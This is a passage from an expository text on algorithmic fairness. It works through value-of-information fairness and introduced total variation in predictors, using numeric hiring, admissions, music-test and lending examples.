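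The first university passes the test only if department choice counts as an essential feature. If the departments are completely segregated by S, counting department choice as essential makes the second university pass too. In general, every utility function passes if the essential features F completely reveal S. The proxy problem can therefore return when F includes a proxy for S, although someone must then defend that proxy as a legitimate ground for the decision.

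An objective can pass the test and still be bad in other respects. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of a hospital that prefers doctors whose patients recover less often. Its utility function is VoI-fair when medical qualifications are the essential feature.

### When the sensitive attribute is itself essential

Sometimes S is exactly what the decision should depend on. An office that pays child benefit has to know who has children, and its utility function rewards that knowledge whatever else the office knows. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that parental status may count as an essential feature here. Fairness then holds trivially, because adding S to a set that already contains it changes nothing. (Their formal definition excludes S from F, so they treat this as a separate case.)

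A benefit office that declares parental status essential passes the test trivially, but so would a firm that declared it essential for hiring. The test cannot distinguish the two cases, so they have to be judged on whether parental status is in fact essential to the decision. Benefits for parents exist to help with the cost of children, so parents and non-parents differ in a relevant way. An employer would have to show that parental status is similarly relevant to the job.

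### Checking fairness from the graph

The graph test from the previous section, with the essential features F as the hypothetical inputs, can sometimes establish fairness without any probabilities. If no path from S to the utility is open given F, the utility function is F-VoI-fair.

With quality of work as the essential feature, the hiring firm's objective does not pass this check, because of the path through hours worked.

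It follows that a utility is always F-VoI-fair if it depends only on the essential features and the decision. Someone who knows the essential features then knows exactly what each decision would yield, so learning S could not improve the choice.

An auditor can therefore start by listing what an objective rewards and crossing out the essential features, since only what remains can make the objective unfair. For the firm, hours worked remain. The firm could call hours essential too, but it would then have to argue that it may penalize an applicant for working fewer hours even when parental leave is the reason.

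Both conditions are sufficient for fairness but not necessary. If the formula for a utility function contains S, there is an arrow directly from S to the utility, and no set of essential features can block that path. The utility function may still be fair if its formula uses S to cancel an advantage or disadvantage that reaches the utility by another path.

### The parental-leave example

In Jørgensen and colleagues' version of the hiring example, the firm's utility is the number of satisfied customers, D·Q·W, where D is the decision (1 or 0), Q is quality of work and W is hours worked. Quality is the only essential feature. The firm may be able to predict parental leave from the application material, for instance from the applicant's gender and age. Jørgensen and colleagues consider hiring to maximise this utility arguably incompatible with EU law, which forbids treating workers less favourably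 for taking parental leave.

They say that knowing about leave *may* raise the firm's utility once it knows quality. It does not always do so. If Q and W are always positive, every hire adds satisfied customers, so the firm does best to hire everyone. Knowing about leave then has no value, and the utility function is fair by the definition. For this knowledge to matter, hiring must have a cost or the firm must have a limited number of places.

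Suppose that a hire costs the firm the value of 30 satisfied customers, so the utility is D·(Q·W − 30). Quality, Q, is 1, 2 or 4 satisfied customers per hundred hours, and each level is equally common. Half of the applicants at each level will take leave. Regardless of quality, people work 2,000 hours on average if they take no leave and 1,200 if they do. In hundreds of hours, average W is 20 without leave, 12 with leave and 16 overall.

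| Quality | Hiring someone who takes no leave | Hiring someone who takes leave | Hiring someone whose leave is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −18 | −14 |
| 2 | +10 | −6 | +2 |
| 4 | +50 | +18 | +34 |

A firm that knew only quality would hire everyone at levels 2 and 4 and earn an average of 12 per applicant. A firm that also knew who takes parental leave would reject those people at level 2 and earn 13. Parental leave therefore has a value of 1 relative to quality, and the utility function is unfair. All of the value comes from level 2, where leave changes the best decision.

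A limit on places has a similar effect, even if hiring costs nothing. If the firm can hire only one applicant in six and knows only their quality, it picks among the people at level 4 and gets an average of 64 satisfied customers from each. If it also knows about leave, it hires only people at level 4 who take no leave, and the average rises to 80.

### Repairing the firm's objective

The simplest repair is to drop hours from the utility. The firm would then have no reason to care about any difference in hours, including differences that have nothing to do with leave. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest a repair that keeps hours but adjusts them:

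D·Q·(W − E(W|S))

E(W|S) is the average number of hours worked by people with the same leave status. Someone who takes leave and works 1,300 hours gets credit for 100 hours more than the average leave-taker, and someone who takes no leave and works 1,900 hours gets a 100-hour deduction.

The repaired function is {Q}-VoI-fair in this example, but unsatisfactory, because it passes by removing the firm's reason to prefer one applicant to another. If hours are independent of quality once leave status is known, as they are here, W − E(W|S) averages zero at every level of quality in both groups. Hiring anyone, however good, then has an expected utility of zero. With the hiring cost included, each hire has an expected utility of −30, so the firm does best to reject everyone.

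Adding back the overall average, E(W), solves this:

D·Q·(W − E(W|S) + E(W))

The average adjusted hours are now 16 in both groups. Once the hiring cost of 30 is subtracted, the three versions compare as follows, with each entry showing the expected utility of a hire:

| Quality | Original: no leave / leave | Published repair: both groups | With average hours added back: both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
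| 1 | −10 / −18 | −30 | −14 |
| 2 | +10 / −6 | −30 | +2 |
| 4 | +50 / +18 | −30 | +34 |

In the last version, a firm that knew quality would hire everyone at levels 2 and 4, whether or not they take leave. Knowing about leave would add no value, so the function is fair, and good workers are again worth more than poor ones. A real firm, which sees only the application material, would hire applicants whose expected quality is above 1.875. It could still use information about leave if that helped it estimate quality. The next section examines when a policy may do so.

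Both repairs depend on hours and quality being independent within each group. Suppose instead that better workers work longer hours and that average quality differs between the groups. An applicant of middling quality may then work more than the average for one group but less than the average for the other. Under the published repair, a firm that knew this applicant's quality would still gain from knowing about leave. The adjustment has to compare people of equal quality, which means using W − E(W|Q and S) + E(W|Q) in place of the adjusted hours. A later section describes a general method of repair.

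How finely the firm records leave also matters. If S shows only whether someone takes leave, a person who takes a year off falls below the average for leave-takers and a person who takes two months off rises above it, so the repaired function still rewards the firm for predicting who will take a long leave. To remove that incentive, S has to include the length of the leave.

### Fair objectives that still reward discrimination

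Jørgensen and colleagues argue that under a fair utility function we need not worry about proxies, because there is no incentive to infer S. The definition does not quite guarantee this, because it requires only that S be useless to somebody who knows the essential features, and real decision-makers usually don't know them.

Suppose a firm's utility from a hire is the sum of two scores, one for quality and one for hours. The quality score is +7 if the work is good and −7 if it is poor. The hours score is +3 if the person takes no leave and −3 if they do. Good and poor workers are equally common in both groups, and a quarter of applicants will take leave.

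| | Takes no leave | Takes leave |
|---|---|---|
| Good work | +10 | +4 |
| Poor work | −4 | −10 |

A firm that knew quality would hire all the good workers and none of the poor ones, whatever it knew about leave. The utility function is therefore {Q}-VoI-fair. But suppose the application form reveals leave but nothing about quality. Hiring then yields an average of +3 for an applicant who takes no leave and −3 for one who does. The optimal policy rejects every applicant who will take leave, even though leave has nothing to do with how well they work.

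Jørgensen and colleagues say they know of no case in which their approach recommends an intuitively unfair policy while another fairness notion would pick a fair one. This appears to be such a case. If the firm deleted the question about leave, it would expect +1.5 from each applicant and hire them all.

The definition is limited because it depends only on which decision is best. In this example, leave changes the utility of a hire by 6 at each level of quality, which is never enough to change a fully informed firm's decision. When the firm has less information, the same difference of 6 determines its decision.

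A stricter condition would detect this. It requires each decision to have the same expected utility for every value of S, given the essential features. The firm's objective fails this condition because hiring a good worker is worth 10 in one group and 4 in the other. Utility functions that depend only on essential features and the decision satisfy it, as do the parental-leave objective with average hours added back and any function that passes the graph check. If the firm adjusted its hours score in the same way, a good worker would be worth 8.5 and a poor one −5.5 in both groups, and the firm would hire everyone even if it could see who will take leave.

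## When an optimal policy may use the attribute

An organisation whose utility function passes the test still has to choose a policy, and the inputs it can observe may include the sensitive attribute. Jørgensen and colleagues allow a fair policy to use the attribute if, like any other input, it improves the decisions.

### The definition of a fair policy

Suppose a utility function is F-VoI-fair. A policy is then *F-VoI-fair* if it meets two conditions:

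- No other policy that uses only the usable decision inputs has a higher expected utility.
- Each input that the policy uses has value relative to the other inputs it uses.

If the utility function is unfair, no policy qualifies, so a firm that gains from avoiding future parents has to change its objective first.

The second condition matters when several policies are equally good. Suppose a college knows only each applicant's group, S, which is unrelated to ability. Its utility is the ability of each applicant it admits, measured so that the average applicant has an ability of 0. As Jørgensen and colleagues point out, admitting everyone from one group and nobody from the other is then an optimal policy, because every policy has an expected utility of 0. Since S has no value here, the second condition rules this policy out. The college must ignore S, for example by admitting everyone, rejecting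 everyone or drawing lots.

Whenever there is an optimal policy, there is also one that meets both conditions. We can find one by starting with all the usable inputs and repeatedly dropping one that has no value relative to the rest, until every remaining input adds value. Dropping these inputs doesn't lower the best achievable expected utility, so a policy that is optimal for the final set of inputs is optimal overall.

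The final set of inputs can depend on which input is considered first. Suppose the college also records each applicant's school, and the school matches S exactly. Neither input adds information once the policy has the other, so the definition allows the policy to use either one but not both. The choice does not affect the applicants, because the college can make the same decisions about the same people either way. It could still matter to a court that treats direct use of S differently from use of a proxy.

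The second condition also applies to whole inputs rather than individual decisions. Once S is useful for judging some applicants, a policy may also use it to break ties for others, when admitting and rejecting them have the same expected utility. The policy can then still discriminate arbitrarily, which the condition is meant to prevent, but on a smaller scale.

### Correcting a biased grade

A fair objective can require a policy that uses S, because the policy may need S to interpret the other inputs. In the earlier example of the college with biased grades, an applicant's grade is ability + αS, where S is +1 or −1 and is independent of ability. The utility function is fair with ability as the essential feature.

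If the college observes both the grade and S, the VoI-fair policy admits an applicant when grade − αS is positive. With α set to 1, two applicants might look like this:

| Group (S) | Grade | Ability | Decision from the grade alone | Decision from the grade and S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | admit | reject |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | reject | admit |

A college that ignores S makes the wrong decision about both applicants. Because ability is normally distributed, a college that admits everyone whose ability is above some cutoff c has an average utility per applicant equal to the height of the standard normal curve at c. With S, the cutoff is 0 in both groups, so the average is 0.399 (the 0.40 given earlier). Without S, a grade above 0 means an ability above −1 in one group and above +1 in the other. The curve has the same height at both points, so the average is 0.242 (the earlier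 0.24).

The difference for the applicants is larger. The college that ignores S admits 84% of the favoured group and 16% of the disadvantaged group, although the two groups are equally able. It rejects about two thirds of the disadvantaged applicants whose ability is above average. The college that uses S admits half of each group.

Excluding the attribute would guarantee that two applicants with a grade of 0.5 get the same decision, even though one has an ability of −0.5 and the other 1.5. Jørgensen and colleagues credit a similar point to a 2017 paper by Matt Kusner and others that proposed *counterfactual fairness*. In a noisier version of this example, that criterion would force the college to ignore grades as well as S. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) also warns that definitions of fairness that require removing protected characteristics have serious statistical limitations,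 although removing them can feel natural in a drive for equity.

A fair policy can therefore use a biased input if its other inputs allow it to correct the bias. Jørgensen and colleagues appeal to this when they let the policy use a controversial risk score in their analysis of criminal reoffending.

The value of the correction depends on how accurately the college estimates the bias. If the college subtracts the wrong amount, the cutoff for ability moves away from 0 by the size of the error, upwards in one group and downwards in the other. A college that subtracts a bias of 1 when the true bias is 0.5 earns 0.352 per applicant, the same as if it had ignored S. It also favours the group that the grades had put at a disadvantage. In this example, a correction in the right direction is better than none as long as it is less than twice the true bias.

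### When the college cannot observe the group

If the college sees only the grade, it has to estimate ability without knowing S. Ability equals grade − αS, so the best estimate is the grade minus α times the best estimate of S. For a grade of g, the best estimate of S is tanh(αg), where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to +1 and passes through 0. The expected ability of an applicant with a grade of g is therefore

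g − α·tanh(αg)

With α set to 1, this is positive for grades above 0 and negative for grades below 0, so the optimal policy admits everyone with a positive grade. Jørgensen and colleagues identify this as the VoI-fair policy but call it seemingly unacceptable because it does nothing about the bias. They suspect that no policy available to the college is acceptable and conclude that the college needs better data.

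However, their policy is optimal only if α is between −1 and 1. If the bias is larger, the grade indicates so much about an applicant's group that a different policy is optimal. With α set to 2, an applicant with a grade of 1 most likely comes from the favoured group and has an expected ability of −0.93, while an applicant with a grade of −1 has an expected ability of +0.93. The optimal policy admits applicants with grades between about −2 and 0 or above about 2. It yields 0.345 per applicant, compared with 0.054 for admitting every applicant with a positive grade.

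This policy admits 52% of the favoured group and 48% of the other. The grade has become a proxy for S, and the college uses it to undo most of the bias. Knowing S would add only 0.054 to the college's expected utility, compared with 0.157 when α is 1, so a larger bias can make the attribute less valuable. But the policy would be hard to defend to applicants, because someone with a grade of 1 could have got in by doing worse in the exam.

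### Grades that are less accurate for one group

Jørgensen and colleagues regard VoI-fairness as necessary but not sufficient for a fair policy, and they accept that a VoI-fair policy can look unfair. They say that, as far as they know, this happens only when the available data allow no clearly better policy. The firm in the previous section that rejected everyone who would take leave counts against this claim, because it would have hired those people if it had deleted the question. We can test the claim further on their own examples.

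In one example, grades are unbiased but more accurate for one group than for the other. Ability has the same distribution in both groups, with an average of 0, and the college gains from admitting someone only if their ability is above 1. A grade is ability plus random noise, with a variance of 1 in the first group and 2 in the second. To estimate ability, the college has to shrink each grade towards the average, and less reliable grades further. Its best estimate is half the grade in the first group and a third of the grade in the second. The estimate reaches 1 at a grade of 2 in the first group and 3 in the second, so these are the thresholds of the VoI-fair policy.

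The policy admits 7.9% of the first group and 4.2% of the second, although 15.9% of each group have an ability above 1. An applicant with an ability of 2 has a 50% chance of admission in the first group and a 24% chance in the second. The second group gets fewer places because its able members have a harder time showing that they are able, even though nobody at the college is prejudiced against the group and the objective rewards only ability.

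To see whether another policy would be better, suppose the groups are equally large and compare the following:

| Policy | Admitted from the first group | Admitted from the second group | Utility per 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds of 2 and 3 (VoI-fair) | 7.9% | 4.2% | 17.4 |
| Best policy with equal admission rates | 6.0% | 6.0% | 16.5 |
| Best policy that ignores the group | 4.0% | 7.6% | 13.7 |

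Ignoring the group reverses the gap instead of closing it. The second group's noisier grades are more spread out, so more of them clear the common threshold of about 2.48. This is only one example, and the next section discusses how exclusion can affect the gap more generally.

Jørgensen and colleagues object that equal admission rates would require the college to admit some applicants it expects to be unqualified or reject some it expects to be qualified. That is true, but in this example neither mistake is large. The least promising applicants admitted from the second group have an expected ability of 0.90, the most promising applicants rejected from the first group have an expected ability of 1.10, and the college loses about 5% of its utility. Someone could reasonably think this policy is fairer and worth the loss.

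The objection gets stronger as the second group's grades get noisier. If those grades were pure noise, the VoI-fair policy would admit nobody from the second group, and equal admission rates would reduce the college's utility by about 98%. So whether a better policy exists depends on how unequal the data are and how much utility the college should give up for equal rates.

### Hiring by hair length

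In the earlier example, a firm hires for heavy physical work, and one group is stronger on average. The firm's utility function is fair if strength is the essential feature. But if the firm knows only each applicant's hair length, which differs between the groups but is unrelated to strength within each group, the VoI-fair policy hires people whose hair length is typical of the stronger group. Jørgensen and colleagues find this intuitively unfair, noting that a haircut before the interview could change the decision. They add that the policy is not clearly worse than a *constant policy*, which treats all applicants alike.

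Suppose the groups are equally large, their average strengths, measured from the break-even point, are +1 and −1, and their average hair lengths, on a suitable scale, are also +1 and −1. Strength and hair length vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. The best policies for different inputs are then as follows:

| What the firm observes | Hired from the stronger group | Hired from the weaker group | Expected utility per applicant |
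|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | the same share of both groups | the same share of both groups | 0 |
| Hair length | 84% | 16% | 0.34 |
| Group | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Strength | 84% | 16% | 0.58 |

The firm has the same hiring rates whether it selects on hair length or strength, but it hires different people. A member of the weaker group who is strong enough for the work is certain to be hired if the firm measures strength, but has a 16% chance if it looks at hair length, the same as a weak member of the group. An auditor who compared only hiring rates would therefore miss what is wrong with the hair-length policy.

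A lottery would give everyone the same chance, but the firm would lose its entire gain of 0.34. Whether the lottery is a better policy depends on how much the firm's interests should count, so the reply that no policy is clearly better is at least defensible here.

The reply is less convincing if the firm can also observe the group. Hair length then adds no useful information, so the second condition removes it, and the VoI-fair policy hires everyone from the stronger group and nobody from the weaker one. Economists call this *statistical discrimination*, judging individuals by the average of their group. The stricter fairness condition from the previous section does not prevent it, because the firm's utility depends only on strength and the decision. Deleting the group from the inputs would at least leave the weaker group some chance of being hired. Deleting hair length as well would make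 the firm treat everyone alike.

Both this firm and the college with biased grades use S to estimate an essential feature that they cannot observe. The college combines S with an applicant's grade to work out that applicant's ability. The firm has no information about anyone's individual strength, so it can learn only about the group from S. The definition treats the two uses alike because both raise expected utility, but the case for allowing the college's use seems much stronger.

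### A bias that the group cannot correct

In another variant of the college example, knowing S does not help with the bias. Members of group +1, and members of group −1 with below-average ability, get a grade equal to their ability. Members of group −1 with above-average ability get a grade equal to the negative of their ability. An applicant from group −1 with a grade of −1 is therefore equally likely to have an ability of 1 or −1. The college's expected gain from admitting anyone in group −1 is 0, whatever their grade.

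Jørgensen and colleagues write that any optimal policy is VoI-fair in this case, including some that admit nobody from group −1, and that they are unsure which available policy is fairest. But under their own definition, the only VoI-fair policy is the one based on grades, which rejects every member of group −1. A college that sees only grades does best to admit applicants with positive grades, all of whom belong to group +1. A negative grade of g comes from group +1 with probability one third and from group −1 with probability two thirds, so the applicant's expected ability is g/3, which is negative. Admitting only applicants with positive grades earns the college 0.199 per applicant. A college that also knows S cannot earn more, because it gains nothing on average from anyone in group −1. S therefore has no value relative to the grade, and the second condition forbids its use.

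The college could earn the same 0.199 per applicant by admitting members of group +1 with positive grades and tossing a coin for each member of group −1. This would admit half of each group. The groups are equally able, so many people would consider this fairer than excluding one of them. The coin-toss policy breaks the second condition because the college has to know S to decide whose application depends on the coin.

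This looks like a defect in the definition. The second condition is supposed to stop a college from using an irrelevant attribute to discriminate, but here it stops the college from using the attribute to avoid excluding a group. Dropping the condition isn't a good remedy, because that would again allow the arbitrary policy in the first example.

### Undesert

Jørgensen and colleagues also support their reply with a measure of how far a policy is from an ideal one. The ideal is an *oracle policy*, which admits exactly those applicants whose admission has positive utility. It is usually impossible to follow because nobody knows these utilities in advance. The measure applies when rejecting someone has a utility of 0. Write u for the utility of admitting a particular applicant. The *undesert* of a decision is

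- −u if the college admits the applicant although u is negative;
- u if the college rejects the applicant although u is positive;
- 0 otherwise.

The undesert of a decision is the oracle's utility for that applicant minus the utility achieved. No policy can affect the oracle's utility, so minimising expected undesert is the same as maximising expected utility. The VoI-fair policy therefore has the lowest expected undesert of any available policy. This result adds little to the case for the policy, because it only restates that the policy is optimal.

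The measure is more informative when the college can observe S. The college can then choose the best policy for each group separately, so a VoI-fair policy minimises expected undesert within each group as well as overall. In the example with unequally accurate grades, expected undesert is 0.058 in the first group and 0.074 in the second. No policy based on the same data can lower the second figure, so the only way to equalise the two is to make worse decisions about the first group, for instance by adding noise to its grades. That would help no one in the second group.

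But undesert counts an undeserved admission and an undeserved rejection as the same kind of error, although one benefits the applicant and the other harms them. For the college with a bias of 1 that cannot observe S, expected undesert is 0.157 in both groups. In the favoured group, it comes entirely from admitting people with below-average ability, and in the other group, entirely from rejecting people with above-average ability. By this measure the policy treats the groups equally, although it admits 84% of the favoured group and 16% of the other.

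Equalizing admission rates in the example with unequally accurate grades raises the second group's rate from 4.2% to 6.0%, but it also slightly raises expected undesert in that group, because the extra places go to people whose expected ability is just below the bar. In the coin-toss example, undesert in group −1 is 0.399 per applicant whether the college admits all, none or a random half of the group. The measure therefore cannot be used to settle the disputes in which the reply is most doubtful. It describes how well a policy serves the objective, while people who object to these policies are usually concerned about who bears the errors.

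### From objective to policy, step by step

Jørgensen and colleagues summarise their approach in a flow chart for decisions that involve a protected attribute. With the notes that accompany it, it amounts to this procedure:

1. Choose a utility function and the essential features.
2. Test whether the sensitive attribute has value relative to the essential features. If it does, modify the utility function until it doesn't.
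3. Find the optimal policy for the available inputs, leaving out any input that adds no value.
4. Judge whether this policy is ethically acceptable. If so, use it.
5. If not, reconsider the essential features and the original utility function. A hospital whose objective favours doctors with fewer recovering patients would find its mistake here.
6. If the objective and the essential features still seem right, collect better data and find the optimal policy again.

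When better data are not available, they suggest the VoI-fair policy may be the best option left. They advise against adding further fairness constraints to it, for the reasons in the example with unequally accurate grades.

The flow chart has no formal criterion for its fourth step, which relies on intuition. Intuitions about fairness can shift with the way people approach a problem. In an experiment reported in *Utility on the brain* (Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald, 2025), people who used a utility-based framework to evaluate algorithmic decisions chose different fairness metrics than people without such guidance. Users of the flow chart also have to think in terms of utility before they judge the policy, which may influence the judgement that is supposed to serve as a check. An organisation could reduce this risk by assigning the fourth step to people who took no part in the first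 three.

Each case needs a different improvement in the data. The college with biased grades needs to record S. For the group with less accurate grades, Jørgensen and colleagues recommend reducing the noise. A second, independent exam for that group would make its average grade as accurate as a single grade in the other group, and both groups would then be admitted at a rate of 7.9%. The college whose grades do not show the ability of group −1 gains nothing from S, but a pass/fail test of whether applicants are above average would be enough to correct its decisions. The firm that hires by hair length needs a strength test.

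Jørgensen and colleagues leave open how to decide in general which data to collect. Choosing data by its value of information can lead to the wrong choice even when the utility function is fair. For the firm that knows only hair length, asking applicants for their group would raise expected utility from 0.34 to 0.50, and a strength test would raise it to 0.58. If the test costs over 0.083 more per applicant than the question, the firm gets more expected utility after costs by asking the question and hiring only from the stronger group.

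## What excluding or supplying the attribute does to a predictor's group gaps

Organisations often train a model to predict an outcome, such as a default or a test result, and then act on the prediction. The model learns from *labels*, the known outcomes of past cases. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) proves that even an optimal model's predictions can differ more between groups than its labels do. The labels therefore need not be at fault when predictions differ between groups, though people tend to suspect them. Supplying the sensitive attribute can remove the excess difference, much as it helped the college with biased grades.

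### Introduced total variation

Write Y for the label, Ŷ for the prediction and S for a sensitive attribute with the values 0 and 1. *Introduced total variation* (ITV) is the absolute group gap in average predictions minus the absolute group gap in average labels:

ITV = |E(Ŷ | S = 1) − E(Ŷ | S = 0)| − |E(Y | S = 1) − E(Y | S = 0)|

A model widens the gap in the labels if its ITV is positive, reproduces it if ITV is zero, and shrinks it if ITV is negative. A model that is always right has an ITV of zero. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring for English-language learners, uses nearly the same measure under the name "bias amplification".

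In one of Ashurst and colleagues' examples, a model uses only job applicants' degrees, in either mathematics or statistics, to predict whether they will pass a hiring test. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%. Mathematics degrees are held by 80% of the men and 20% of the women, so the pass rate is 50.6% for men and 49.4% for women.

The size of the gap in the predictions depends on the *loss function*, the penalty for errors that training minimises. *Squared error* is (Y − Ŷ)², so the best prediction is the probability of passing. *Zero-one loss* is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, so the best prediction is the more likely result.

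| | Mathematics | Statistics | Average for men | Average for women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual pass rate | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.012 |
| Prediction under squared error | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.012 |
| Prediction under zero-one loss | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Under zero-one loss, the model predicts certain success for one degree and certain failure for the other, although the degrees differ by only two percentage points. ITV is 0.588 under zero-one loss and zero under squared error. Supplying gender would not help, because it adds no information about the result once the model has the degree, so the developers would have to change the loss function.

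### When an optimal predictor adds a gap

To find out when this can happen, Ashurst and colleagues use an influence diagram, treating the prediction as the decision and the negative of the loss as the utility U. X denotes the model's inputs.

Their Theorem 11 covers all loss functions. It gives the condition under which a graph allows some model of the data in which every optimal predictor has a positive ITV. The condition is that at least one input W in X is

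- a requisite observation, one that an optimal predictor may need; and
- d-connected to S when nothing else is known.

This condition is necessary because, if no requisite input is connected to S, some optimal predictor uses only inputs that are independent of S. Its average prediction is then the same in both groups, E(Ŷ | S = s) = E(Ŷ), so it cannot add to any gap. To prove that the condition is also sufficient, the researchers construct an example for every graph that meets it, in one case by generalising the hiring test. One useful input that correlates with the attribute is usually enough to meet the condition.

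Theorem 13 is about a better-behaved class of loss functions, called *P-admissible*, for which the expected label E(Y | X) is an optimal prediction. Squared error belongs to this class, and so does cross-entropy, a common loss for models that output probabilities. With a P-admissible loss, every optimal predictor can have a positive ITV only if the graph meets the condition of Theorem 11 and, in addition,

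- S is not among the inputs X; and
- S is d-connected to U given X.

These additional conditions are that the attribute is missing from the inputs and that the graph admits value of information for it. In the hiring test, the degree blocks every path from gender to the result, so gender has no value of information and a model trained with squared error adds no gap. Theorem 13 gives only necessary conditions, so a graph can meet them all without producing a gap.

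### Why supplying the attribute works

It follows directly that, with a P-admissible loss, there is no incentive to introduce a gap when the model receives S (Corollary 14).

1. With inputs X and S, the optimal prediction is Ŷ = E(Y | X, S).
2. The average prediction in group s is therefore E(E(Y | X, S = s) | S = s).
3. Averaging the expected label over everyone in a group gives the group's average label, E(Y | S = s).

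When the model receives S, each group's average prediction equals its average label, so the two gaps are equal and ITV is zero. If the model does not receive S, it predicts E(Y | X), which averages over the groups. The third step then holds only if adding S would not change the expected label.

For squared error, the value of S is the average of (E(Y | X, S) − E(Y | X))². If this value is zero, the model makes the same predictions with and without S, and ITV is zero. A nonzero ITV under squared error therefore proves that S has value, which the graph alone cannot prove.

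The predictive value of a sensitive attribute S may be tiny. If two groups are equally large and supplying S changes the gap in predictions between them by d, expected squared error may fall by as little as d²/4. For a change of four percentage points, that is 0.0004. A developer who drops S because it barely improves accuracy may therefore still change the group gap.

### The music test

Ashurst and colleagues illustrate the corollary with a music course. A model uses the result of an initial test to predict who will pass the final test. Half of the students are women, and half of each gender have high aptitude. The final test is unbiased, and 95% of high-aptitude students and 5% of the rest pass it. The initial test is biased, because all the high-aptitude men pass it but only 90% of the high-aptitude women do. Of the low-aptitude students, 5% pass the initial test.

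The label gap is therefore zero, since half of each gender passes the final test. But 52.5% of the men and only 47.5% of the women pass the initial one. The optimal predictions are as follows:

| | Zero-one loss | Squared error | Squared error, gender supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who failed the initial test | 0 | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| Men who failed it | 0 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Women who passed it | 1 | 0.905 | 0.903 |
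| Men who passed it | 1 | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Introduced total variation | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 |

(The published table has 0.01 for men who failed, but the stated probabilities give 0.05, because every man who fails has low aptitude.)

As with the biased grades, gender helps to interpret the test. Supplying it reduces the expected squared error by only about 1%, from 0.0860 to 0.0851, but removes the entire gap.

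The prediction for women who failed the initial test rises from about 0.10 to 0.14, while the prediction for men who failed falls by about as much. For women who passed, it falls slightly, from 0.905 to 0.903, because fewer able women pass, so a somewhat larger share of the women who pass have low aptitude. Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that an able woman who passed may consider this unfair.

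Her complaint looks stronger if we compare students of equal aptitude:

| Average prediction | Women, gender withheld | Men, gender withheld | Women, gender supplied | Men, gender supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High aptitude | 0.824 | 0.905 | 0.826 | 0.907 |
| Low aptitude | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.174 | 0.093 |
| Everyone | 0.480 | 0.520 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Among high-aptitude students, women are 0.081 behind men whether or not the model uses gender as an input. Including gender closes the overall gap because it puts low-aptitude women 0.081 ahead of low-aptitude men. Of every 1,000 women, 525 fail the initial test, and only 50 of them have high aptitude. The model's inputs don't distinguish those 50 from the rest, so it raises the prediction for all 525. An ITV of zero therefore guarantees equal treatment only on average, and most of the correction can go to people the biased test did not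 harm.

### How often gaps arise in random models

A graph that meets the conditions may still produce no gap. To see how often a gap appears, Ashurst and colleagues used the pycid library to generate random graphs with six variables and random probabilities. They drew 1,000 models that met the condition of Theorem 11 and 1,000 that met the conditions of Theorem 13. ITV exceeded 0.01 in 20% of the Theorem 11 models under zero-one loss and in 16% of the Theorem 13 models under a P-admissible loss. Changing the number of variables or the density of arrows made little difference.

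The researchers consider these proportions large. Still, at least four in five random models had no gap above one percentage point, and real hiring or lending data do not come from randomly drawn probabilities. The simulation shows that the examples are not isolated cases, but it does not measure how common such gaps are in practice.

### Thresholds bring the gap back

Corollary 14 is about predictions that can take any value between 0 and 1, but a school that uses the music predictions to offer places must accept or reject each applicant. If it accepts everyone with a prediction above 0.5, it accepts exactly those who passed the initial test, whether or not gender is an input, so the gap is again 0.05. Gender has no value for this decision because it never moves anyone's prediction across the threshold.

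Applying a threshold to a model's predictions can create a far larger gap between groups than the training labels contain, even when the attribute is the model's only input. In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) describe a company that used to hire 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male applicants. It trains a model on these decisions with gender as the only input, then hires everyone whose predicted probability of being hired is at least 50%, which means every man and no women. Plecko and Bareinboim attribute 2 points of this 100-percentage-point gap to the labels and 98 to rounding the predicted probabilities to yes or no. In data on reoffending from Broward County, Florida, they found that rounding had a pronounced effect along every causal path they examined from race to the prediction.

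Rounding can also hide a gap. In the earlier loan example with repayment rates of 90% and 80%, the lender approves everyone, even though the predictions differ by ten percentage points.

Ashurst and colleagues point out that a random decision preserves the corollary's result. The music school could accept each applicant with a probability equal to the prediction, and women and men would then have the same acceptance rate. But the school would reject some strong applicants by chance. Its decisions would match the final test result 83% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the threshold. The problem does not arise when the outcome is a quantity, such as the sum an insurer pays a customer.

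### Supplying the attribute reproduces biased labels

Under Corollary 14, the gap in the predictions equals the gap in the labels, which is desirable only if the labels are fair. In another example from Ashurst and colleagues, a model learns to imitate people who score résumés. The reviewers give mathematics and statistics degrees 5 points each, but they unfairly add 1 point for men and subtract 1 for women, so the labels have a gap of 2. Men hold 80% of the mathematics degrees, and women hold 80% of the statistics degrees.

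A model that uses only the degree scores mathematicians at 5.6 and statisticians at 4.4. Its gap between men and women is 0.72, which is already unfair because it comes from penalising statisticians for having a degree that many women choose. But if the developers supply gender, the optimal model gives both degrees the same credit and reproduces the reviewers' full gap of 2. Excluding gender therefore reduces the overall unfairness here, whereas it creates unfairness in the music test. Comparing the accuracy of the two versions can't distinguish these cases, because supplying gender improves the model's predictions of the labels in both.

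### Tests on trained models

The theorems describe optimal predictors, but a trained model can fall short of optimal because it has too little data or is too simple. Several recent studies compare models trained with and without a sensitive attribute, which gives some idea of how well the theory applies to trained models.

The closest match is *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), which used 79,251 loans from an American online platform to train two models of default risk. The first model used neither race nor gender, and the second used estimates of both, inferred mainly from names. The first underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. The second model's predictions matched the observed default rates in every group, as Corollary 14 implies for an optimal model.

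In this case the correction widened the gaps in predicted risk, because Black borrowers and men did default more often. Coots and colleagues estimate that approval rates would fall by 3 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.5 for men, and rise by 1.5 for women. Yet the two models ranked borrowers by risk almost equally well, with *AUC* scores of 0.665 and 0.667 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

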